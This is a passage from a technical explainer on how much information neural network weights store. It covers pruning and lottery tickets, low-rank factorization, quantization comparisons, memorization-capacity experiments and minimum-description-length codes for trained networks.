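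The mask takes fewer bits if the positions are partly predictable. Suppose half the columns of a matrix keep 90% of their weights and the other half keep 10%. Half the weights remain overall, but the mask takes 0.47 bits per weight instead of 1. In a 2:4 pattern, each group of four has six possible arrangements, so an ideal code needs (log₂ 6)/4, or about 0.65 bits per weight. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, notes that the hardware format uses a full bit. A 2:4 network with four-bit values and one 16-bit scale per 128 weights therefore takes 3.125 bits per weight, the same as a three-bit network with the same scales and no weights removed.

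### Lottery tickets

Networks that remain accurate after heavy pruning are usually hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception. Their hypothesis states that a randomly initialized network contains a small subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone, in no more steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket and search for it as follows:

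1. Give the network random starting weights and save them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a fraction of the weights, usually the smallest 20%.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train again, and repeat from step 3 until the network is small enough.

Frankle and Carbin's smallest network, LeNet, has 266,000 weights and classifies handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its accuracy was 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%. As a control, they kept the remaining weights in the same positions but gave them new random starting values. Accuracy then began to drop below the full network's at 21% instead of 2.9%, so the starting values matter as well as the positions.

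The method was less reliable on deeper image classifiers. VGG-19, with 20 million weights, yielded winning tickets only when the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training. A subnetwork with 1.5% of the weights then matched the full network's accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) cites work in which, at relatively large learning rates, the original starting weights gave no advantage over new ones.

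Larger networks needed a change to step 4. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, rewound the remaining weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, rewinding to epoch 6 of 90 let them remove 80% of the weights with no loss of accuracy.

The follow-up by Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, offers a partial explanation. A pruned ResNet-50 whose weights were reset to their initial values reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a randomly pruned one. The researchers then trained two copies of a network from the same checkpoint, on the same data in different orders, and averaged their weights in various proportions. They called the network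 stable if every average worked about as well as the copies. Pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable, and the larger networks became stable some way into training. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) describes the related idea that rewound tickets already lie in the same low-loss region as the fully trained network.

A winning ticket can give a very short description of a network if the receiver has the training data. For LeNet with 3.6% of its weights, the mask takes 0.22 bits per original weight, or about 7 kilobytes in all, and a short seed can reproduce the starting weights, which the receiver then trains. If the receiver lacks the data, the sender must include the trained values, which at four bits each would raise the total to about 12 kilobytes, or 0.37 bits per original weight.

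This shows that LeNet had far more parameters than its task required, and 0.37 bits per parameter is an upper limit for that network if four-bit values are accurate enough. It does not show that a typical parameter holds so little. Each surviving weight takes about 10 bits, including its share of the mask, and the mask contains information about the task because it comes from training the full network many times. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the pattern of connections is adapted to the task. In the larger networks, the rewound weights also depend on the data, so they cannot be regenerated from a seed alone. Retraining preserves accuracy but does not reproduce the original network's individual predictions. Pruning damages language models much more at 70%, which is a reason not to apply LeNet's figure to them.

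### Low-rank factorization

A matrix can also have fewer independent numbers than entries. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple layers,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each uᵢ is a column of unit length, each vᵢᵀ is a row of unit length, and the singular values σᵢ run from largest to smallest. Truncated SVD keeps the first r terms. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values, and no other matrix of rank r has a smaller error.

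A rank-1,024 factorization of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix stores a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix and a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix. Together they have 8.4 million numbers, half of the original 16.8 million. Above rank 2,048, the two factors would be larger than the matrix they replace. An encoder can save a little more because many pairs of factors have the same product. It can usually fix a 1,024 by 1,024 block of one factor without changing the product, which leaves 44% of the original count to store.

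If the matrix's entries are independent draws from a bell curve, a rank-1,024 approximation loses about 38% of the sum of their squares. Removing the half of the entries with the smallest magnitudes loses only 7%, though it requires a mask to record which entries remain. Low-rank factorization therefore works well only if a few directions dominate the matrix or its inputs.

Most recent methods take the inputs into account. Suppose a weight matrix W has just two nonzero entries, 3 and 1 on its diagonal, and its two independent inputs have sizes 1 and 10. Plain SVD keeps the 3 and drops the 1, which causes a squared output error of 1² × 10² = 100. Dropping the 3 would cause an error of only 9. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) solves this by whitening. It finds a matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, where X is the matrix of inputs, applies SVD to WS, drops the smallest terms and multiplies the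 result by S⁻¹. The square of each dropped singular value then equals the squared output error it causes. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) also chooses a separate compression ratio for each matrix.

*SliceGPT* (2024) uses principal component analysis to rotate the signals between layers so that the directions with the most variation come first. It then deletes the directions with the least variation, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. This leaves a smaller dense network that needs no mask.

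Trained weight matrices are usually close to full rank. A random starting matrix has full rank, and training adds changes to it without removing the random part. Each training example adds a rank-one change, the product of one column and one row, but over a long run these changes come from varied text and point in many directions. Compression results are consistent with this. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) reports a perplexity of 9.07 for LLaMA-7B with 40% of its parameters removed, which it describes as a 78.7% improvement on earlier SVD methods. The original model has a perplexity of 5.68, so the compression still adds 0.68 bits per token.

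Fine-tuning adapts a network that already works, usually for a narrower purpose and with much less data, so changing the weights along a few directions can be enough. LoRA therefore leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to W. At rank 8, the thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the full count. Sun and colleagues applied LoRA to two kinds of matrix in their pruned LLaMA-7B. This added 0.06% to the parameter count and lowered the perplexity of the 2:4 version from 11.53 to 8.24. Full retraining lowered it to 7.02 but took much more computation. LoRA's success shows that low-rank updates are useful, though unrestricted fine-tuning may not produce them. A low-rank update also doesn't make the network smaller, because the updated matrix still has nearly full rank.

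### Comparison with quantization at equal bits

The table collects results from 2025 and 2026. Bit counts include masks and scales but exclude the token matrices. The GSM8K scores come from 250 problems, so their margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

| Compression | Network | Retraining | Bits per original weight | Perplexity | Added loss, bits per token | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
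| 4-bit rounding only (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 4.1 | 6.31 → 6.90 | 0.13 | 60.0% → 54.0% |
| 2:4, 8-bit values (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 5.0 | 6.31 → 17.82 | 1.50 | 60.0% → 2.8% |
| 2:4, 4-bit values (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B | none | 3.1 | 6.31 → 18.61 | 1.56 | 60.0% → 3.2% |
| 2:4, 16-bit values (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 billion tokens | 9.0 | 6.31 → 8.13 | 0.37 | 60.0% → 61.2% |
| 2:4, 4-bit values (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 billion tokens | 3.1 | 6.31 → 8.45 | 0.42 | 60.0% → 58.0% |
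| 2:4, 4-bit values (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 billion tokens | 3.1 | 6.31 → 8.53 | 0.43 | 60.0% → 29.2% |
| 3-bit rounding only (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 3.1 | 7.23 → 12.37 | 0.77 | – |
| 2:4, 4-bit values (Qin) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | none | 3.1 | 7.23 → 22.98 | 1.67 | – |
| Low rank, 40% fewer parameters (*Dobi-SVD*) | LLaMA-7B | ranks tuned | 9.6 at 16 bits each | 5.68 → 9.07 | 0.68 | – |

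Without retraining, 2:4 pruning does more damage than rounding. At 3.1 bits, it did more than twice as much damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qin attributes this to the error from the missing weights, which extra precision cannot remove, whereas each extra bit reduces the error of dense rounding. For weights from a bell curve, dense three-bit rounding leaves a squared error of 7.5%. A 2:4 pattern with four-bit values leaves 13.9%, nearly all of it from the missing weights.

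Scattered zeros are more competitive. With four-bit values, the same calculation gives them an error of about 7.8%, close to that of three-bit rounding. Frantar and Alistarh found that setting half of OPT-175B's weights to zero and storing the rest at four bits gave a perplexity of 8.29, while storing all the weights at three bits with GPTQ gave 8.68. The combination of zeros and four-bit values also gave lower perplexity on the other OPT networks with at least 2.7 billion parameters. But they compared it only with GPTQ, and better three-bit methods now exist.

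Some claims for combining pruning with quantization rest on incomplete bit counts. *Compression Trinity* (2026) reports that the combination is more accurate than quantization alone. Qin points out that one earlier comparison, SLiM, compared a 2:4 network with four-bit values to a two-bit network, although the mask brings the pruned network to 3.1 bits per weight.

Retraining makes pruning usable, but quantization still needs fewer bits per weight for a similar increase in loss. Sparse-Llama, the 2:4 network retrained on 13 billion tokens, uses 3.1 bits per weight, and its loss rose by 0.42 bits per token. AF1 raised the loss of the closely related Llama-3-8B by 0.39 at 2.5 bits per weight, without retraining the weights. Quantization-aware training raised it by 0.38 at two bits.

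Pruning does little harm to ternary networks, but it also saves little space. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) trained networks that kept at most six of every eight weights. This restriction raised the perplexity of the largest 16-bit network by 0.45, to 16.48, and that of the ternary version by only 0.17, to 17.87. If a third of the weights are zero, most groups of eight ternary weights already contain at least two zeros by chance. The restriction therefore rules out few arrangements and reduces storage only from 1.58 to 1.55 bits per weight.

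The case for pruning is stronger when a network needs to keep only some of its abilities. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) tested a mixture-of-experts network, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Rounding the weights to three bits barely lowered its scores on programming tests. At smaller sizes, removing the experts least useful for programming and keeping the rest at four to five bits scored significantly better than rounding alone on one programming test and tied with it on another. The pruned network is specialized for programming, so its size doesn't set a limit on how many bits the original's full range of abilities needs.

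Pruning often damages reasoning before the damage is clear in other measures. Qin retrained a 2:4 network on one billion tokens and reached almost the same perplexity as Sparse-Llama, 8.19 compared with 8.13 at 16 bits, but the network scored 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with Sparse-Llama's 61.2%. Its GSM8K score jumped within the first 250 million tokens and then barely moved, while perplexity kept falling. Sparse-Llama had 13 times as much retraining but also used different text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra retraining or the text restored its mathematical ability.

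At 3.1 bits, the 2:4 version of Qwen3-8B scored 18 points lower on GSM8K than the dense three-bit version, but 10 points higher on a test of finding information in long documents. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, cites studies in which quantized networks kept most of their reasoning ability while pruned ones collapsed at moderate sparsity, and another in which four-bit quantization significantly hurt performance on complex tasks.

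## Measuring how much a network can memorize

Quantization and pruning give upper limits on the number of bits a network needs, while memorization tests give lower limits. An experimenter trains a network on random data, then checks how much of the data it can reproduce. If it reproduces a million random bits, its weights must hold at least a million bits, since the information has no other source. Networks of that design therefore have a capacity of at least a million bits, and a compressed copy that still reproduces the data needs at least about that many.

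### Two bits per weight in a perceptron

A perceptron is the simplest kind of neural network. It multiplies N inputs by N weights, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is not. Suppose we choose P random inputs and toss a coin to label each one 0 or 1. There are 2ᴾ possible sets of labels, and Cover (1965) counted how many of them a perceptron can fit:

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)].

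With two weights and four inputs, the count is 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, half of the 16 possible sets of labels. The fraction is exactly half whenever P = 2N. When N is large, a perceptron can fit almost any set of labels if there are somewhat fewer than 2N inputs, and almost none if there are somewhat more. It can therefore store about 2N random labels of one bit each, or 2 bits per weight. Gardner (1988) reached the same figure with methods from statistical physics.

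This calculation treats the weights as real numbers with infinitely many digits, so their precision does not limit how much the network can memorize. To fit each label, the weights only need to lie on one side of a boundary, and changing a digit far after the decimal point rarely moves them across it.

For larger networks, researchers have to measure capacity by experiment. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks that feed their own state back in at each step to attach random labels to random inputs. A network that gets a fraction p of b labels right has stored

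b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits. For 1,000 labels, 90% accuracy gives 531 bits, and 50%, which is no better than guessing, gives none. A search program adjusted the number of labels and the training settings, often over thousands of runs, to make this figure as large as possible. The networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter and about 5 on average, with only small differences between designs.

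### Random tokens

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, applied the same idea to small language models. They defined what a network has memorized about a piece of data as a difference between two code lengths:

memorized bits = (bits needed to encode the data without the network) − (bits needed with it).

The second term is −log₂ of the probability the network assigns to the data. Ordinary text makes the result hard to interpret, because a network can predict the answer to a sum either by having memorized it or by knowing how to add. Morris and colleagues therefore used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Learning one sequence does not help predict another, so the network cannot generalize. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. If a trained network assigns a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰,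 the second term is 100 bits, and the network has memorized the other 604.

Networks with the GPT-2 architecture and 100,000 to 20 million parameters were trained for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. The networks memorized small datasets completely. As the data grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off, and the largest total served as the estimate of capacity. For a network with 6.86 million parameters, this estimate was 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, the average capacity in bfloat16 was 3.51 bits per parameter, with values from 2.86 to 3.94. These are lower bounds, because training may not find the weights that store the most.

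The average in float32 was 3.83 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits let each parameter store only 0.32 more bits of data, about 2% of the added space. The extra digits may hardly affect the output, as in the perceptron, or training may be unable to set them accurately enough to store anything. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but both imply that doubling the file size adds little capacity.

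Rounding the weights of such a network to four bits would not necessarily preserve its 3.5 bits per parameter. An output depends on sums over many weights, and training at 16 bits need not confine the important information to the first few digits of each weight.

### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts instead of arbitrary tokens. They generated short biographies of invented people, each with a randomly chosen name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Apart from the name, these facts carry 47.6 bits per person. For N people and P parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

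R = (N/P) × [(log₂ N₀ − L_name) + (log₂ S₀ − L_facts)],

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and the two L terms are the network's average losses in bits on a person's name and facts. Stock phrases such as "was born on" do not count.

Suppose the network perfectly learns the data about a million people. Each name contributes log₂(160 million/1 million) = 7.3 bits, which brings the total to about 55 bits per person, or 55 million bits for the whole set. A network with 27.5 million parameters would then hold 2 bits per parameter.

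That is close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found. Networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best networks stored about 1 bit per parameter. Architecture made little difference at 1,000 repetitions, and even networks without feed-forward blocks stored about as much. The stored facts were also usable, since networks fine-tuned on questions about half the people could answer questions about the other half.

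The difference between 2 and 3.5 bits may partly reflect the amount of training. In the random-token experiments, a dataset of 36,000 sequences would have passed through the network about 57,000 times. In the biography experiments, the network also has to learn varied sentence templates, which take up space but add nothing to R.

### Why four-bit rounding did so much damage

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of their trained networks with a software package based on GPTQ. Rounding to eight bits had almost no effect, even on networks storing 2 bits per parameter, but rounding to four bits reduced the most that any network stored to 0.7 bits per parameter. This is hard to reconcile with the results for ordinary language models, where even round-to-nearest at four bits added only 0.13 bits per token to the loss of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

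Rounding to four bits must harm biography networks that are only half full, as well as those near capacity. No four-bit network held more than 0.7 bits per parameter, even though the experiment included networks with many more parameters than their data required. If a network holding 1 bit per parameter had lost nothing when rounded, the highest value would have been at least 1. Rounding may still be harmless to networks holding less than about 0.7 bits per parameter.

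The quantizer could also be the cause. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) repeated the test on networks with 27 million parameters, using round-to-nearest, AWQ, GPTQ and NF4 (a four-bit format whose values are spaced to suit weights that follow a bell curve). They also trained networks with rounding from the start. The table gives the bits of fact stored per parameter.

| Weights | Rounded after training, best method | Trained with rounding |
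|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, no rounding | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.41 |

At four bits, GPTQ (0.14) did no better than simple rounding (0.14), so its failure in the earlier experiment was not specific to one piece of software. Yet four-bit weights can store at least 1.23 bits each if training takes the rounding into account. The format therefore has enough capacity, but standard methods fail to preserve the facts when they convert a network that learned them at 16 bits. Paudel and Sheshappanavar did not test quantizers with learned codebooks, such as AQLM, which might do better. In their low-bit networks, they also rounded the token matrices to four bits, whereas most GPTQ software leaves these at 16. This may explain why their result was so much lower than 0.7.

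When memorization is measured by code length, a network that is confidently wrong about one fact loses bits that it earned on others. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count a negative total as zero. Under the usual learning-rate schedule, their ternary networks fell to 0.16 bits per parameter, mainly because they became far too confident in their guesses about birth months, though they predicted the other facts about as well as before. A score near zero therefore does not prove that the weights have lost all the information.

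The third possible cause is that the usual tests measure average loss, which rises little when a network forgets rare facts. Suppose a network with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, stores 1 bit per parameter about facts that each appear 100 times in the text. Storing them saves 8 billion × 100 = 800 billion bits over the whole text, or about 0.05 bits per token. If the network forgot all of these facts, its average loss would rise by less than Llama's did under simple four-bit rounding. Forgetting more common facts would be noticeable. If the network stored 2 bits per parameter about facts that each appear 1,000 times, losing them would add about 1 bit per token.

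Networks trained on ordinary text show a similar split. *Bits and Memories* (2026) tested how well networks could recite passages from their training data. Rounding a 410-million-parameter network to NF4 raised perplexity by about 70% but eliminated nearly three-quarters of the verbatim recall. The average correct recitation fell from about 28 of 32 tokens to 12. But exact recitation is a strict test. If the chance of getting each token right falls from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting 32 in a row falls from 72% to 19%. The 70% rise in perplexity is also much larger than the 9% for Llama, so rounding harmed more than this small network's recall.

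*Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) tested factual recall directly in Llama3-8B and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 networks. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits generally reduced recall, especially in the smaller networks of each family, but occasionally improved it. Such improvements would be very surprising if four-bit rounding routinely erased two-thirds of the knowledge stored in such networks.

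These results suggest that much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure, and much of the rest from the method of rounding. Four-bit rounding preserves common knowledge in large networks but may destroy much of the rare knowledge.

### Storage in adapters

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token experiment on networks already trained on Wikipedia text. They trained all 2.2 million weights in one version, and in the others they froze those weights and trained only the thin matrices of a LoRA adapter.

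With all the weights trainable, the network stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier float32 figure. The result depended heavily on the length of training, since it was only 3.04 after 16,000 steps and took 256,000 to reach 3.95. Adapters stored less per trainable parameter:

| Adapter | Trainable parameters | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
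| Rank 5, feed-forward matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |

Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 networks with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits, and those figures were still rising when training stopped.

How much a parameter can store depends on where it is and on the network around it. In one test, Tan and colleagues attached a rank-16 adapter to a frozen network with random weights, and the adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter. The frozen network's output scale was so small that no token could receive a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that multiplied the outputs raised the figure to 3.23 bits per parameter.

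They also used the same adapter to teach a network three-digit addition in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate given answers, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded the network's own correct answers. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter had stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples, though both adapters had the same capacity. When the researchers hid two-digit secrets in the training data, the supervised adapter stored 92% of their bits and the GRPO adapter stored none.

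### Whether networks trained on text are full

The same distinction applies to whole networks, which can only memorize random tokens but can learn general patterns from ordinary text. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web pages, they counted a passage as memorized only to the extent that a network predicted it better than a stronger reference model did. As the dataset grew, memorization by this measure rose and then fell. With enough data, the networks could complete passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. By then they had learned mostly general patterns, which the method deliberately excludes, so it cannot measure how many bits such a network holds.

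One reason to think that large language models are full is that their training text is far larger than what they can store. Morris and colleagues describe a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.5 bits per parameter, the model can store 28 billion bits, but the text takes up 56 trillion, 2,000 times as many. In their experiments, predictions on new text began to improve only when the data exceeded the network's capacity. They suggest that a network with no room left for individual passages has to learn patterns the passages share.

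Tests of factual knowledge in deployed models offer some support. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Scores rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation. Estimating a single model's size from its score is imprecise, with a 90% prediction interval running from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

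Li also found no clear improvement over time among 100 models after accounting for their size. According to earlier work that Li cites, the number of parameters needed for a given score on general benchmarks has halved about every three and a half months. Li argues that better training can compress skills such as reasoning, but not unrelated facts, each of which takes up a certain number of bits.

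We would expect this lack of progress if memory for facts were full, but there are other explanations. Larger networks may learn more from facts they see only a few times, and developers may have used the gains in efficiency to improve skills other than recall. The scores also do not measure bits per parameter. A founding year carries about 9 bits, so 1,400 of them would come to less than 13,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what even the smallest of these networks could store. To connect the scores to capacity, Li relies on the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter measured in the synthetic experiments.

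Allen-Zhu and Li provide the best evidence that a network can fail to learn facts even when it has unused capacity. They mixed useful biographies with seven times as much junk text, which described people who appeared too rarely for the network to remember them. After 100 presentations of each useful fact, the networks had stored up to 20 times less useful information than networks trained without the junk. They had also learned almost nothing from the junk, so most of their capacity was unused. After 1,000 presentations, they stored within a factor of 1.3 of the useful information that networks trained without junk stored after 100. Marking each useful biography with a special token reduced the shortfall after 100 presentations from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Web text contains many facts that appear only a few times among unrelated material, so large networks may well have similar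 unused capacity.

A network can also waste capacity by storing the same fact twice. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained networks with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, written both as biographies and as questions with answers. The two formats competed for capacity even though they contained the same facts. A better description could store each fact once.

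Results from quantization-aware training also suggest that a typical network needs fewer than 3.5 bits per parameter for what it does. With two bits per weight, Llama-3-8B lost only 3.4 points of average accuracy on five tests. If the original model did hold 3.5 bits per parameter, much of that must have been duplication or knowledge that the five tests did not cover, such as rare facts.

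## Description lengths computed from data and training

Memorization tests need random data because the experimenter can't otherwise know how much there was to memorize. For ordinary text and images, researchers can use the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978. It ranks models by how few bits a sender needs to transmit both the model and the data encoded with it.

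### Sending the model and then the data

The most direct version is a two-part code, with total length

L(M) + L(D|M).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, here the weights. L(D|M) is the number of bits needed to describe the data once the receiver has the model, which is the cross-entropy loss summed over the dataset. Extra information in the weights is worth sending only if it reduces L(D|M) by more than it increases L(M).

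*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) used this total as the training objective for very small networks. One task was to predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. The researchers wrote each weight as a fraction, so that 1/10 takes fewer bits than 1117/50,000. The length of a fraction has no useful gradient, so they used a genetic search instead of ordinary training. They started the search from a network that already solved the task perfectly. The table shows where the search ended under three objectives.

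| Objective | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total | Extra bits on test strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 | 0.1% |
| Data bits plus a penalty on squared weights | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 | 11.4% |
| Data bits only, with a cap on network size | 430 | 1,488 | 1,918 | 13.0% |

Minimizing the data bits alone saved 41 bits on the training strings but added 291 bits to the network, which then predicted new strings worse. Still, the network with the shortest total is not always perfect. On strings with two kinds of matched brackets, the search replaced a perfect 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that needed 2% more bits than the ideal on test strings.

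Two-part codes work badly for ordinary image classifiers. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) calculates the number of bits needed to send the labels of an image collection to someone who already has the images. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training labels. Without any model, they take log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each, or 166,000 bits in all. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits before any labels are sent. Pruning and quantization don't reduce this enough, since the compressed network in the paper's comparison still took over 14 million bits.

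### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

A code that uses 32 bits for every weight may store more precision than the network needs. Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, proposed training a range of values for each weight instead of a single number. Each weight has its own bell curve Q, and training adjusts the curve's centre and width. A wide curve means that the network works with almost any value in the range.

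To use such a network, the sender draws a value for each weight at random from its curve. The bits-back argument shows that this value effectively takes fewer bits to send than other numbers with as many digits. Suppose the sender and the receiver have agreed on 16 equally likely values for a weight, and four of them work equally well.

1. The sender takes two bits from another message that is waiting to go out, say 10, and uses them to pick one of the four good values.
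2. The sender transmits the chosen value, which takes four bits, and then the data.
3. The receiver decodes the data, runs the same learning algorithm on them and finds out which four values were good.
4. The receiver sees which of the four the sender picked, and so recovers the bits 10.

The weight took four bits, but two of them also carried part of the other message, so its net length is two bits, or log₂(16/4). Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit Wallace with introducing this idea in 1990, three years before Hinton and van Camp.

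For bell curves, the net cost of a weight is the KL divergence between Q and a bell curve P that the two sides agreed on in advance:

KL(Q‖P) = log₂(σ_P/σ_Q) + [σ_Q² − σ_P² + (μ_P − μ_Q)²] / (2σ_P² ln 2),

where μ and σ are the centre and width of each curve. Let P have centre 0 and width 1. A weight with centre 0.5 and width 0.25 then costs 1.50 bits, and doubling its width lowers the cost to 0.64 bits. A weight whose curve matches P costs nothing, because any value drawn from P will do. The variational code adds up these costs and the average number of bits for the data.

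Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a network with 521 weights that predicts how effective a peptide molecule is from 128 measurements. They trained it on only 105 molecules. With ordinary weights and no limit on their information, the squared error on new molecules was 97% of the error from always guessing the average. Noisy weights lowered it to 29%, and a standard penalty on large weights lowered it to 32%.

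The shortest description Hinton and van Camp found was of a network that predicted worse than this one. All its weights but one were equal, and it predicted roughly the average for every molecule. They called this a serious embarrassment for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights. To get a useful network, they had to start with a weak penalty on information and raise it gradually.

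Blier and Ollivier also used a variational code to show how description length differs from memorization capacity. They trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Information in the weights made up about half of the description length with true labels and none of it with random labels. Ordinary training can make such a network memorize random labels, but this doesn't shorten the description, because storing each label in the weights takes at least as many bits as it later saves.

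### Sending the data without the weights

In a prequential code, the sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks and agree on the training procedure, including the random seed. The sender encodes the first item with the untrained network's predictions, and both sides then train on it. They use the updated network for the second item and repeat the process for the remaining items. At the end, both have the same trained network, even though the sender never sent the weights.

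The simplest case is a coin of unknown bias. The sender and receiver both start with an imaginary count of one head and one tail, and they predict each toss from the counts so far. Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, heads, tails. The predicted probabilities of these results are ½, ⅔, ¾ and ⅕, so the message takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits. At the end, both sides estimate the chance of heads at ⅔. If the receiver had known this estimate from the start, the message would have taken 3.34 bits. It is 0.98 bits longer because the receiver had to learn the estimate from the tosses.

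Blier and Ollivier retrained their networks at intervals instead of after every label. The table gives code lengths in thousands of bits, including the model. The lengths for the three two-part codes are lower bounds because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels.

| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
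| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace (explained below) | over 9.3 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The prequential code was less than a fifth as long as the variational code on MNIST and about half as long on CIFAR-10. The networks used for it were also more accurate. These results surprised Blier and Ollivier because variational training directly minimizes the variational code length. They suggest that the training may not find the best bell curves, or that independent bell curves may be too simple to describe which sets of weights work. They doubt the choice of P matters much, since several alternatives gave similar results.

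The length of a prequential code is also an upper limit on how much a network has learned about the labels, because what it learned accounts for only a share of the message. On MNIST, the whole message took 4,100 bits, or about 510 bytes. By comparison, the mask alone for the smallest LeNet winning ticket took about 7 kilobytes. This comparison is fair only if the receiver already has the images, the training program and enough computing power to repeat the training many times.

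Part of the message's length reflects how slowly the network learns rather than what it has learned by the end. On CIFAR-10, the best network began to beat uniform guessing after about 1,000 labels, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its bad early predictions. Blier and Ollivier shortened the message by switching between networks as the data grew.

### From a loss curve to bits per parameter

The price of learning can be calculated for a large language model if we know how its loss falls during training. Suppose that after n tokens the loss is

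L(n) = L∞ + B n^(−β),

where L∞ is the loss after unlimited training and β is between 0 and 1. The prequential code for D tokens takes the area under this curve, which is

L∞ D + B D^(1−β)/(1−β).

If the receiver had the final network from the start, the same text would take D times the final loss, or L∞ D + B D^(1−β). Subtracting this leaves the excess code length:

excess = B D^(1−β) × β/(1−β).

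On a graph of loss against tokens, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, is a convenient example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 smaller networks to plan it, as described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the networks' losses with the scaling law given earlier, L = A N^(−α) + B D^(−β) + E. For a network of fixed size, E and the parameter term stay constant throughout training, so their sum serves as L∞.

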